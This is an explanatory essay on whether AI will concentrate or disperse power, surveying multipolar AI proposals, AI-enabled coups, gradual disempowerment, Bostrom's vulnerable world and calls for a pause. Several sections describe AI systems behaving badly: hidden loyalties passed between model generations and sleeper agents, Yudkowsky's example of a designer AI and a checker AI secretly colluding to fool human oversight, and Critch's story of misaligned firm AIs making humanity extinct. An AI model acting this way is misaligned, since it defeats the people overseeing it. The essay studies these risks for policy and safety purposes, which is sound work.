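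A reader commenting on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* pointed out that having more leading AI systems raises the chance that at least one is well aligned, but also the chance that at least one is badly aligned. Suppose, for illustration, that each system independently has a 70% chance of being trustworthy. A single system would have a 30% chance of being untrustworthy. With five systems, the chance that at least one is trustworthy is 99.8%, but the chance that at least one is untrustworthy is 83%. Five systems are therefore safer than one only if the trustworthy systems can usually restrain the untrustworthy ones.

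One commenter suggests that humans who could never defeat a superintelligent AI alone might still decide a conflict between two of them by siding with one. People could also learn more from a debate between AI systems of unrelated design, because such systems seem less likely to collude to deceive the audience.

### What its supporters would build

In the WIRED essay, Brin proposes that every powerful AI have a registered identity, with a "Soul Kernel" kept in a specific piece of computer hardware. The rest of the system could run anywhere, and the kernel would work like a driver's licence. Customers and rival AI systems could query it and refuse to deal with any system that did not answer. A weaker AI would need a registered one to vouch for it. Brin wants the identity tied to hardware because future AI systems might get around a purely digital register, even one on a blockchain, the kind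 of shared ledger that cryptocurrencies use.

The scheme's main attraction is that refusals to do business could spread faster than legislation. They would put pressure on an AI that needs customers, but an AI that steals what it needs, or gets it from its owner, could ignore them.

Separate registration does not guarantee separate interests either. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges that AI systems could divide themselves into units at will, but might find it hard to keep those units sincerely competing. He also accepts that some entity has to make the rules, because competition quickly breaks down without them.

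Peterson and colleagues argue that computer security has to come first, because an AI can break any rule enforced by a machine it can hack. They point to seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security. The proof holds however intelligent the attacker is, as long as its assumptions about the hardware are correct. But a manufacturer could hide a back door in the chip, and they also say that a security mechanism that costs even 3% more than its insecure competitors is very unlikely to become widespread.

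They would also build a network of automated watchers to look for dangerous weapons and monitor one another. The watchers would reveal information to humans only when it met criteria agreed in advance. The paper's precedent is ThinThread, an NSA surveillance system that kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The NSA cancelled it shortly before the September 2001 attacks.

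The watchers would have the physical means to stop any watcher that malfunctioned, and together would hold "an effective monopoly of force". That comes close to a singleton, but with many parties sharing control. The transition could also be dangerous. If one country finishes its defences before the others, it can attack them safely, and the others may strike first out of fear. The paper calls for all sides to deploy at once, but acknowledges that it has "no simple answer" to the problem.

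The Foresight Institute's later book *Gaming the Future* extends the strategy from security to cooperation. According to Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), the book predicts that a variety of AI systems will let people replicate the checks and balances of the US Constitution. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes some of the tools this might require. A personal AI could search for and negotiate deals for its owner. AI systems able to read one another's code could verify in advance that each would keep its promises. The Foresight Institute spends three to five million dollars a year funding work in this area, a tiny amount by the AI industry's standards.

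Naam (2026) would rely more on the market. In *Plural AI*, an interview from November, he considers several competing companies with closed models much less risky than a single laboratory. He would add open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer has published the trained system's numbers, or weights. He would also like developers to check AI systems using systems from other developers. He compares AI to the printing press, and cites a papal bull of 1501 in which Alexander VI declared that the Church had to control the presses. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the Church's power, but not for the world.

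Naam also argues that wide access helps people defend their own computers. He expects software defence to win in the long run but intrusions to get worse first, because attackers adopt new tools faster. Recent evidence fits his short-term prediction. *Open-weight models*, a running list from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

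The evidence on defence is less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious software flaws that 21 notable organisations disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given selected partners early access to that closed model to find and fix bugs. So defenders can benefit from powerful AI even if its developer doesn't publish the weights, at least if the developer selects them for access.

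Supporters of plural AI disagree about what to divide. Naam's open weights would disperse AI. Brin wants mutual policing among a limited number of identifiable AI systems, and he describes AI that spreads endless copies of itself through the internet as chaos. An open-weight model can spread this way, and nobody can keep a complete register of the copies. Naam could answer that a register gives too much power to whoever runs it.

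They also differ on who should hold AI to account. For Brin and Hall, AI systems mostly hold one another to account. Barak expects people, institutions and legislators to make the choices. He wants engineers to build the distribution of power into AI from the start, but does not describe how. He doubts that a central authority could be a temporary step, because violent revolutions in the name of freedom have often led to authoritarian regimes.

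### How evenly capability is spread

All these proposals assume that several parties will have AI systems of similar strength. The lead has changed often in recent years. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for even four months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and mid-2026, with the median model leading for about seven weeks.

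Some of those changes were between models from the same company and so did nothing to balance power. Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes between laboratories since March 2023. That is still frequent, which suggests no company has yet turned a lead into a lasting advantage. But the index covers only models that Epoch AI can score, so a company that kept its best system to itself could be much further ahead than the index shows. The danger that plural AI is meant to prevent might start with such a system.

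Open-weight models are somewhat behind, and Epoch AI's estimates of how far have grown.

| Published | What Epoch AI compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

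Epoch AI first put the overall gap at about 7 points on the index, then at 8 points in its May 2026 update. That was still the newest overall figure on its list in late November. The later estimates cover particular skills, so they do not prove that the overall gap has widened further.

Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with tests whose questions were private. If that applied to Epoch AI's overall estimate, open models would be nearly eight months behind. The same analysis notes that some outside companies run open models badly, which lowers the models' scores and makes the gap look larger.

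Whether four or eight months is close enough depends on the task. A model from eight months ago can still audit a newer model's accounts or find an ordinary bug in its code, but it may be much less useful against a new kind of cyberattack, especially one that takes hours. The figures give Naam good grounds for saying that nobody has a monopoly at present, but they do not show that the runner-up could stop the leader.

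### What would change their minds

Naam says he would reconsider plural AI if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. He does not say how large a risk would be material or what would convince him. Timing also matters because a government can restrict a closed model when new evidence appears, but nobody can recall open weights after thousands of people have downloaded them.

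Barak asks people to be empirical about both the risks of AI and the effectiveness of safeguards, so evidence should in principle change his mind, though he does not say how much would be enough. Peterson and colleagues come closer to proposing a test, in response to Bostrom's warning that a confined superintelligence might persuade its handlers to release it, however secure its computer. They find it implausible that people are that gullible but cannot rule it out, and they suggest experiments to measure human gullibility before AGI arrives. If people proved easy to persuade, secure computers alone would not keep an AI within agreed rules.

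Brin names no evidence that would change his mind. He ends the WIRED essay by admitting he does not know whether his approach will work, but insists that nothing else can. But he says the approach needs AI systems that are truly separate, so evidence that rival systems could not stay separate would count heavily against it.

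## The case that AI will remove the checks we have

Supporters of plural AI want to use rival AI systems as new checks. Other writers worry more about losing existing checks, many of them unwritten. For example, the US Constitution has no clause requiring a president to have soldiers willing to follow him, because in 1787 no ruler could do without them.

In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball describes how rulers depend on the people they govern. Ball works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but writes in his own name. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police to supply force, officials to organise it, and taxes on what people earn or produce to pay for it. All these people could withdraw their help, so rulers had to bargain with them. Ball argues that AI may end this bargain if autonomous weapons replace the soldiers, software replaces the officials, and the state can fund itself with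 revenue from data centres.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument in *Against Against Handover*. Some high officials in democracies may secretly wish to be tyrants, he writes, but they can't become tyrants while they need workers and soldiers who believe in democracy. Once AI can do both jobs, a small group could take over. The defenders of freedom would then have to defeat every attempt.

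Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs many willing people, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". Ordinary people also have some leverage because they can sell their labour, which a ruler can't take and use without them, even if he locks them up.

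The formal checks depend on these informal ones. A judge's order to release a prisoner works only if the jailer obeys the judge rather than the president. Madison relied on officials' ambition to make them resist one another, and a human jailer may also have his own reasons to resist, such as fear of a later trial or a cousin among the prisoners. An automated jail would have no such motives unless someone built in a substitute.

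### Whose refusal can stop a coup

Suppose a president loses an election, declares the result void and refuses to leave. Today he would need a lot of help to stay in power, but much less if he had capable AI that obeyed only him.

| What he has to do | Who could refuse today | Who could refuse if AI obeys only him |
|---|---|---|
| Plan in secret | Aides, lawyers and officers | Nobody, if AI does the planning |
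| Occupy the capital | Commanders and their soldiers | Any human troops that remain |
| Keep ministries running | Civil servants | The few officials AI has not replaced |
| Control the news | Editors and broadcasters | Owners of independent networks |
| Survive a general strike | Workers in ports, hospitals and power stations | Workers in jobs AI cannot do |
| Pay for it all | Taxpayers and lenders | Owners of data centres he does not control |

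Even a rare refusal can matter, because one person can expose a secret plan. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot involving 1,000 people then has a 0.7% chance of staying secret, while one involving ten has a 95% chance. These numbers are invented, and real plotters influence one another, but a plot is easier to hide when fewer people are involved.

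Human refusal is an unreliable check even now. Soldiers who expect a coup to succeed may join it for their own safety. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, if they could stop other forces from intervening. The argument is that AI would remove a check that sometimes works, and that nobody has designed a replacement.

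Some people could still refuse to build or use the obedient AI. Engineers have to train it to put the president above the law, a company has to sell it, and generals have to agree to use it. But they would have to refuse months or years before the coup, when the president had only asked for a dependable system and had broken no law. There would also be far fewer of them than soldiers.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

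Davidson and colleagues consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and can control robots able to replace soldiers. They make no claim about how many leaders would use it to try to seize power.

In the simplest case, AI systems openly obey one leader. A head of state might press for such systems in the armed forces despite the law, and rivalry with other countries might rush the military into accepting them. Loyal AI in the civil service would help him even without robot soldiers, because it could watch opponents, censor them and spread propaganda. After a coup, he could replace strikers with AI, and eventually the supporters who had brought him to power. He might then no longer have to keep some people satisfied, as even dictators must now.

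AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The chief executive of an AI company might tell its AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would then do the same to its successor, until the company was selling these systems to the army. Military robots running them could pass every security test and later carry out a coup. The report points out that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Those experiments show that hidden goals are possible, but they fall far short of showing that a plot could survive several generations of models and an army's inspections.

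Hidden loyalties would also make AI failures correlated. An entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, so thousands of AI officers in an army might in effect provide only one check.

The third danger is that a few people could have exclusive access to AI capabilities that would help them stage a coup. The report illustrates the possible scale with a projection that the largest AI company could have computers performing about 10²³ operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI becomes as efficient as the brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers. The report treats the upper end as more plausible, but even one million would give one person a larger staff than most governments have.

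With that much help from AI, a few executives or officials could develop autonomous weapons without any human engineers who might blow the whistle. They could also hack the state's existing military robots. According to the report, the risk is much higher if one project is far ahead of the rest, but it remains serious if several companies are similarly advanced, because each company's leaders and the government could still misuse the AI they had.

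### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose their influence over the state without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed human participation. People have some explicit influence through their votes and their choices as consumers, and the rest comes from being needed. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a financial reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, which it would lose if its funding came from taxes on AI profits instead.

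This process can happen without any AI system or person seeking power. A firm replaces its staff because AI is cheaper, and its competitors must do the same or lose business. As AI companies grow richer, they influence politicians and public opinion in favour of further automation, which makes them richer still. Attempts to protect people in one area then meet pressure from the others. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

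Madison's checks are poorly suited to a situation in which no rival is taking officials' power, because they rely on officials noticing a rival doing so. Voters could still elect a government that taxed AI companies heavily or required firms to employ people, so the argument depends on economic pressure eventually overriding voters' choices. The paper gives reasons to expect that pressure, but they do not show that it must override those choices.

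Oil states are a partial comparison, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue rather than by taxing most people's work. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive when a government has a large income that depends little on most citizens' work. However, Norway still needs its people as soldiers, nurses and officials, and highly capable AI might remove that need too.

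Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue but matter little. Parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems that large technology companies run. The candidates compete to offer voters the most generous handouts, while a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

She thinks wealth could produce this more easily than it does today, because AI makes it easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire now has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do the work and manage an organisation that becomes less efficient beyond a certain size. With enough computing power, he could make more copies of an AI worker instead.

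Her other concern is that people may no longer understand what is happening, either because technology changes too quickly for anyone to follow or because powerful people deliberately spread confusion. This would weaken mutual policing, since people can't resist a takeover they haven't noticed. She discussed coups, checks and balances, and the economy after AGI with Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors, in ForeCast's *Checks, Balances, and Power Concentration (with Rose Hadshar and Nora Ammann)* (2025).

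Hadshar accepts that her forecast is far outside historical experience. In her 80,000 Hours article *Extreme power concentration*, she writes that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. In the December 2025 interview, she said that if AI never improved beyond its level at the time, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range. Her argument therefore depends on the prediction that AI will eventually do most or all human work.

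### Could a company overpower its government?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the need to use AI to defend against AI. Software companies already need AI to find flaws before attackers do, and auditors, police and armies may come to need it too. This need gives no single company control as long as several have equally good AI.

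But a small lead could become a large one if AI greatly accelerates AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If capability doubles every year, its AI is 19% more capable than the rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI eight times as capable. The rival will reach that level three months later, but by then the leader may have used its advantage.

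The only AI able to protect the government from the leading company might then be the company's own. If that AI secretly obeyed the chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as though double agents ran the government. The company could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

She considers keeping several companies evenly matched but is doubtful, because it would be hard to arrange and a close race leaves less time for safety work. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would have to verify both. The first requirement would reduce secrecy, but it would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities, as critics of dispersal fear. One reader asked whether it would be better to prevent AI from matching human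 researchers at all.

Recent evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research, but so far by much less than Cotra's scenario requires. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a METR report of 5 November. Four researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the report and concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Doubling the pace in the example would raise the leader's advantage from 19% to 41%. An eightfold advantage would require AI progress to keep accelerating.

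Outsiders can't judge the estimate well, because Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying it was proprietary and could help competitors. Cotra has since warned that some evidence, taken naively, implies extreme superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. She also told critics that the debate needed much more and better evidence.

Governments might take control of AI before a company can overtake them. The blogger Linch, replying to Cotra, thought partial or full nationalisation was more likely, with the executive branch deciding many of the leading AI systems' goals. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states have kept their monopoly on force by absorbing powerful technologies such as tanks, missiles and supercomputers, and he expects them to do the same with AI. He also warns that blindly trusting the state could lead to a self-entrenching concentration of power.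 Taking AI away from a dangerous company helps only if the government that receives it is still subject to checks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar objection. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes him telling CBS that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. He suggested some joint oversight by democratic governments instead. He has an interest in not surrendering his company to one government, but the objection is reasonable regardless. The essay replies that a democratic process would start by deciding whether to build such AI at all, and that nobody voted on this.

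### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

Heads of government play a part in most of that 23%. An autocratic state might pull ahead of democratic countries in AI, or the leader of a democracy might team up with a top AI company, and the post rates these two routes as the most likely. Company-led routes add up to only about 8%, roughly a third of the total risk. The estimate is this low mainly because a company's home government could notice the company's growing strength and step in.

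The 8% figure therefore depends on an existing check continuing to work, and in Cotra's scenario that check fails. A partnership between a president and an AI company would also defeat it, because the government that was supposed to restrain the company would be its partner. The autocratic route is different because better checks inside democracies would not restrain a foreign dictator whose AI was ahead of theirs.

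The author says that the ranges around these figures are wide. The figures combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make a person's guesses consistent with one another, but not accurate. The 23% also applies only if both assumptions hold. Someone who gave that a 50% chance would count 11.5 percentage points from this source, and would have to estimate the danger in other futures separately. The post is more useful for comparing the routes than for giving a reliable overall risk.

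### Why the checks might survive

A country can use AI without putting it under one person's command. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, buying military AI from several suppliers, and ensuring that no single person can direct enough of it to seize power. They believe early action could make the risk very low. Leaders have a reason to agree on such limits now, while none of them knows who would win a struggle for power.

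An AI that refused unlawful orders could in some ways be a better check than a soldier, since nobody could threaten its family. But whoever controlled its training could change every copy at once, which no general can do to a human army. According to the report, a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards, but some would be hard for one person to undo, and leaders may never consider a coup if no easy opportunity appears.

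Rival AI developers might also prevent anyone from gaining exclusive access, as Naam argues, and the lead has changed often enough so far to support him. His argument is a good reply to the fear that one company will get far ahead, but a weaker one to the fear of a president with an obedient army. Alexander points out that even if everyone owned an equally good AI, the armed forces would still have to take orders from someone. After a coup, the new ruler could replace everyone else's AI.

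A state could put military AI under joint control by requiring several officials to consent before it acted inside the country. If all of them had to agree, one honest official could stop a coup. But a president planning a coup would then have to win over only those few officials, instead of thousands of soldiers who might have refused.

AI could also strengthen the people and institutions that watch the government. Page (2026) suggests in *AI and democracy* that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. In ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, Estonia's former chief information officer, Luukas Ilves, is hopeful because citizens may, for the first time, have better technology than their governments. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, had filed one freedom-of-information request in seven years, then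 five in two weeks. Officials will need AI too to answer requests at that rate, or the extra requests could leave the public no better informed.

Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) agrees that AI can improve representation and participation as well as threaten them, but describes current efforts to use AI to improve them as fragmented and "boutique". AI may also work less well for repression than its users hope. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that the technology has inherent weaknesses as a tool for authoritarian rulers.

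Courts and legislatures could benefit from AI too. Hadshar would like several branches of government to have the best AI systems, and she wants better AI tools for making sense of events, according to Qureshi, who interviewed her. To catch abuses quickly, a legislature with such tools could audit a ministry's spending in days, and a court could review thousands of detention cases before the prisoners had spent a month in jail. They would still need people or AI systems to carry out their decisions, so the AI in prisons and the armed forces would have to obey the courts even when the president told it not to.

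## The case for fewer hands, or none

Madison's method assumes that society can survive while the holders of power obstruct one another. Some technologies may be too dangerous for this method, because a single misuse could be fatal. One response is to keep them in very few hands, under an authority strong enough to stop anyone else from getting them. Another is to prevent anyone from building them. People who worry about AI have proposed both.

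### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck.

In his main example, physics differs in one way, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Real atomic bombs use that reaction, but they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make.

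Szilard could not keep this secret for long. He would have to tell other physicists why they shouldn't publish, which would spread the idea. If the government closed physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. The police could seize some batteries and glass, but not all of them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, nihilists and extortionists destroy many cities, and the state executes people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

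Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, and they have no reliable way to solve the gravest problems between them. People's motives also vary widely, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

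Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical that technology is making the world vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Kind | How the disaster happens | Example |
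|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nukes |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| Type-2b | Very many actors each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| Type-0 | Well-meaning people overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

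Dispersal is most dangerous in Type-1, because a few malicious people among millions are enough to cause a catastrophe. In Type-2a, even two holders may be too many if each fears that the other will strike first. A single authority could prevent both dangers, but it might still blunder into a Type-0 disaster. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. If scientists had made a similar mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, the first test in 1945 might have killed everyone.

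Making people kinder would do little to reduce the Type-1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might reduce it by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everybody. Halving the number of willing users makes a decisive difference only if the weapon's power falls within a particular factor of two. On a logarithmic scale, that factor of two covers about 8% of the range from a million deaths to eight billion.

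### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers two remedies and thinks some vulnerabilities would require both. One is policing good enough to stop almost any individual before they act. As an example, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, he estimates, running it worldwide would take less than 1% of world output.

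Surveillance of citizens does not restrain their governments, so the second remedy is a global authority that can compel states to cooperate. It could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send its own inspectors to check, or it could keep an arsenal in case a state cheated. It might also have to make every state watch its own citizens. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country whose constitution protected privacy would put all the others in danger.

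Bostrom does not conclude that the world should build either. He says that the reason to do so strengthens roughly in proportion to the likelihood of the hypothesis, and that other considerations might outweigh it. But he doubts that people could safely wait for a black ball to appear, because they might then have only hours or days to respond. So he discusses building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could turn it on for its own purposes.

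Milder measures could put particular fields in fewer hands. For instance, governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes DNA.

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) recommends similar restrictions for AI. It points out that making an AI system more obedient makes it more dangerous if its owner is malicious, which it calls the "bad principal problem". The paper recommends denying malicious actors access to large computing clusters, protecting model weights from theft and limiting the release of weights for the most powerful models. Each measure conflicts with Naam's hope that almost everyone will have powerful AI. The measures also require someone to decide who is malicious, and a government that makes this decision could deny AI to its opponents.

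### The production web

Naam might reply that most people are not malicious and that competition serves them well. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, thinks competition could still be fatal. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells a story in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system causes it.

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a firm's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all their work.
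2. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so the rest automate too, and some replace even their chief executives.
3. Mostly automated firms in mining, construction and other industries trade with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. This "production web" soon needs nothing from firms outside it.
4. One firm adapts the software to do engineering, including improvements to the software itself. Within a few years most firms in the web have no human workers, though they gave them generous payments when they left.
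5. Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the records they would need to audit them.
6. Goods become cheap and plentiful, so nobody can prove in court that the firms are harming consumers. Even their boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them.
7. People eventually realise that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on them and cannot stop them. The firms gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer live.

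Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand regular reports on what the firms spend and why. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms and grow rich, and stricter countries must follow or lose influence. The outcome is the same in each version, because competition drives it no matter who takes each step. Critch infers that aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough.

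People often respond to the story by asking why a firm whose AI truly served its shareholders would destroy the air they breathe. In the story, the firms' real goals are opaque results of early training and turn out to conflict with people's long-term survival. The story therefore involves misaligned AI, and it does not prove that competition would kill people if every AI system faithfully served its owner.

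Faithful AI would not remove the danger either. Suppose a firm makes $100 million from pollution that costs humanity $1 billion, and its shareholders are one thousandth of humanity. They bear about $1 million of the damage, so an AI that served only them would pollute. This is Bostrom's Type-2b vulnerability. Governments deal with such problems through taxes and regulation, which work only if governments can still make the firms comply.

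The story also gives too little support for the step from dependence to helplessness. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that handing tasks to AI does not permanently disempower people while they keep real power over decisions and can replace the systems. A government that could switch to other suppliers, or run power stations and farms without the web, might still shut it down after step 6.

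Critch wants less intense competition, better ways for firms to cooperate, and AI systems that care about human survival. He does not propose a world ruler. But in the version with competing countries, no government can slow its own firms without falling behind other countries, so governments would need either a binding agreement or an authority above them all.

### Who checks the single authority?

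According to Bostrom, every singleton could solve coordination problems of this kind. It could end arms races and prevent a state or a small elite from using a technological lead to seize enormous resources. But he also says the world would lose outside checks on bad government. A badly governed state today may fall behind its rivals or provoke an invasion, and its people can emigrate, import better technology or copy a more successful country. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton, which might last forever if it also had good enough surveillance.

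So any check would have to come from inside. In his discussion of surveillance, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and showing officials only the information they legitimately need. If this joint control required consent from five of seven parties, any three could stop a government from spying on its opponents, but they could also stop it from finding a real bomber.

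Shamir's scheme could enforce the rule, but one group might still take over all seven parties. Bostrom notes that during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

Madison's argument for large republics would apply most strongly to a world republic, since none could be larger or more varied. But if one party captured its elections, courts and army, dissidents would have nowhere to flee and no foreign government to help them.

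Brin and Naam distrust monopolies of power largely on historical grounds. The strongest version of their claim is that every such monopoly has been abused. Nobody has ever ruled the whole world, so the evidence must come from smaller cases. Stalin and Mao had no effective rivals at home, and their policies caused famines that killed millions. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. It destroyed two Japanese cities in the first weeks, but did not use its monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. Stable democracies also have a near-monopoly of force within their borders, and many have not abused it on anything like Stalin's scale.

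This record supports the claim that rulers whom nobody can remove or resist often do terrible things, but not that every such ruler does. That is still a serious objection to a singleton, because the people under it might have no second chance. The objection applies less to a singleton with reliable internal checks, but nobody has tested such checks on a government without foreign rivals.

Some writers would rather trust AI than people with this authority. In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander distinguishes "successionism", the view that AI should replace humans or override their interests, from "handoverism", the view that aligned AI in control might serve human interests well. He regards the state as a service provider. If people would accept robots that collect the rubbish better than humans, he sees no reason in principle to refuse better robot legislators. An essay in Forethought's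 newsletter goes further and argues for handing control to philosophically reflective AI, on the grounds that such AI is more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly and less likely to make horrendous moral errors.

Bribes and luxury could not tempt an AI that wanted nothing for itself. But if its builders had made a mistake about its values, people would need a way to overrule it, and then it would no longer be in full control. Dario Amodei has rejected governance by AI for the same reason he rejects autocracy. He argues that even if an AI made better decisions, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency.

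### Why some would build nothing

Yudkowsky, whom Peterson and colleagues accused of wanting to build a perfect dictator, now wants nobody to build superintelligent AI. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect it to kill everyone, he rejects the idea that rival systems would protect people. He argues that superintelligent systems might make reliable agreements by reasoning about one another's code. Humans could not take part, because they could not understand the code well enough to know which promises to trust. He therefore expects that twenty superintelligent systems with different aims would cooperate with one another and leave people out.

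He gives an example with two systems. The first has a secret goal of making as many staples as possible, and people ask it to design tiny machines. The second has a secret goal of making paperclips, and people ask it to check the designs for danger. The designer can commit itself to sharing the universe with any checker that lets a dangerous design through. If the checker can verify the commitment, it gains more by approving the design than by reporting it. The two systems then act together, while people still believe the check is independent.

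The Foresight Institute counts code-reading among the tools that would make plural AI work, but Yudkowsky expects AI systems to use it against people. Humans also couldn't decide a conflict between two systems by siding with one if the systems would rather divide everything than fight.

The main reply is that the bargain requires both systems to be untrustworthy. A checker that really wanted to protect people would gain nothing from paperclips and would report the design. One trustworthy system might therefore be enough to expose the others, if people could tell which one it was. The systems might also be unable to verify each other's commitments, since modern AI consists of billions of numbers that are hard to interpret. Whether AI systems collude in practice is partly an empirical question, which experiments have begun to address.

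The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion in December 2026 while criticising the idea of handing control to AI. He thinks AI companies know the idea is deeply unpopular but have no better plan. The only alternative he considers less doomed is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks the others he has seen are either worse or too unstable to last.

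Barak is more hopeful that people could keep control by using aligned AI to monitor other systems and stay ahead of misaligned ones. But he agrees that the current path leads to losing control, and his approach would require a limit on the speed of progress that he doesn't know how to set. Both men therefore want slower AI development. They disagree mainly over whether people could stay in charge once superintelligence exists.

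A long pause might also be necessary for reasons other than the risk of AI takeover. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Wei Dai thinks it likely that at least one of several other problems will remain unsolved without a pause, possibly one lasting decades. One of these problems is that advanced AI may by its nature favour concentration of power, with no good solution. If so, even a perfectly aligned AI could leave most people powerless.

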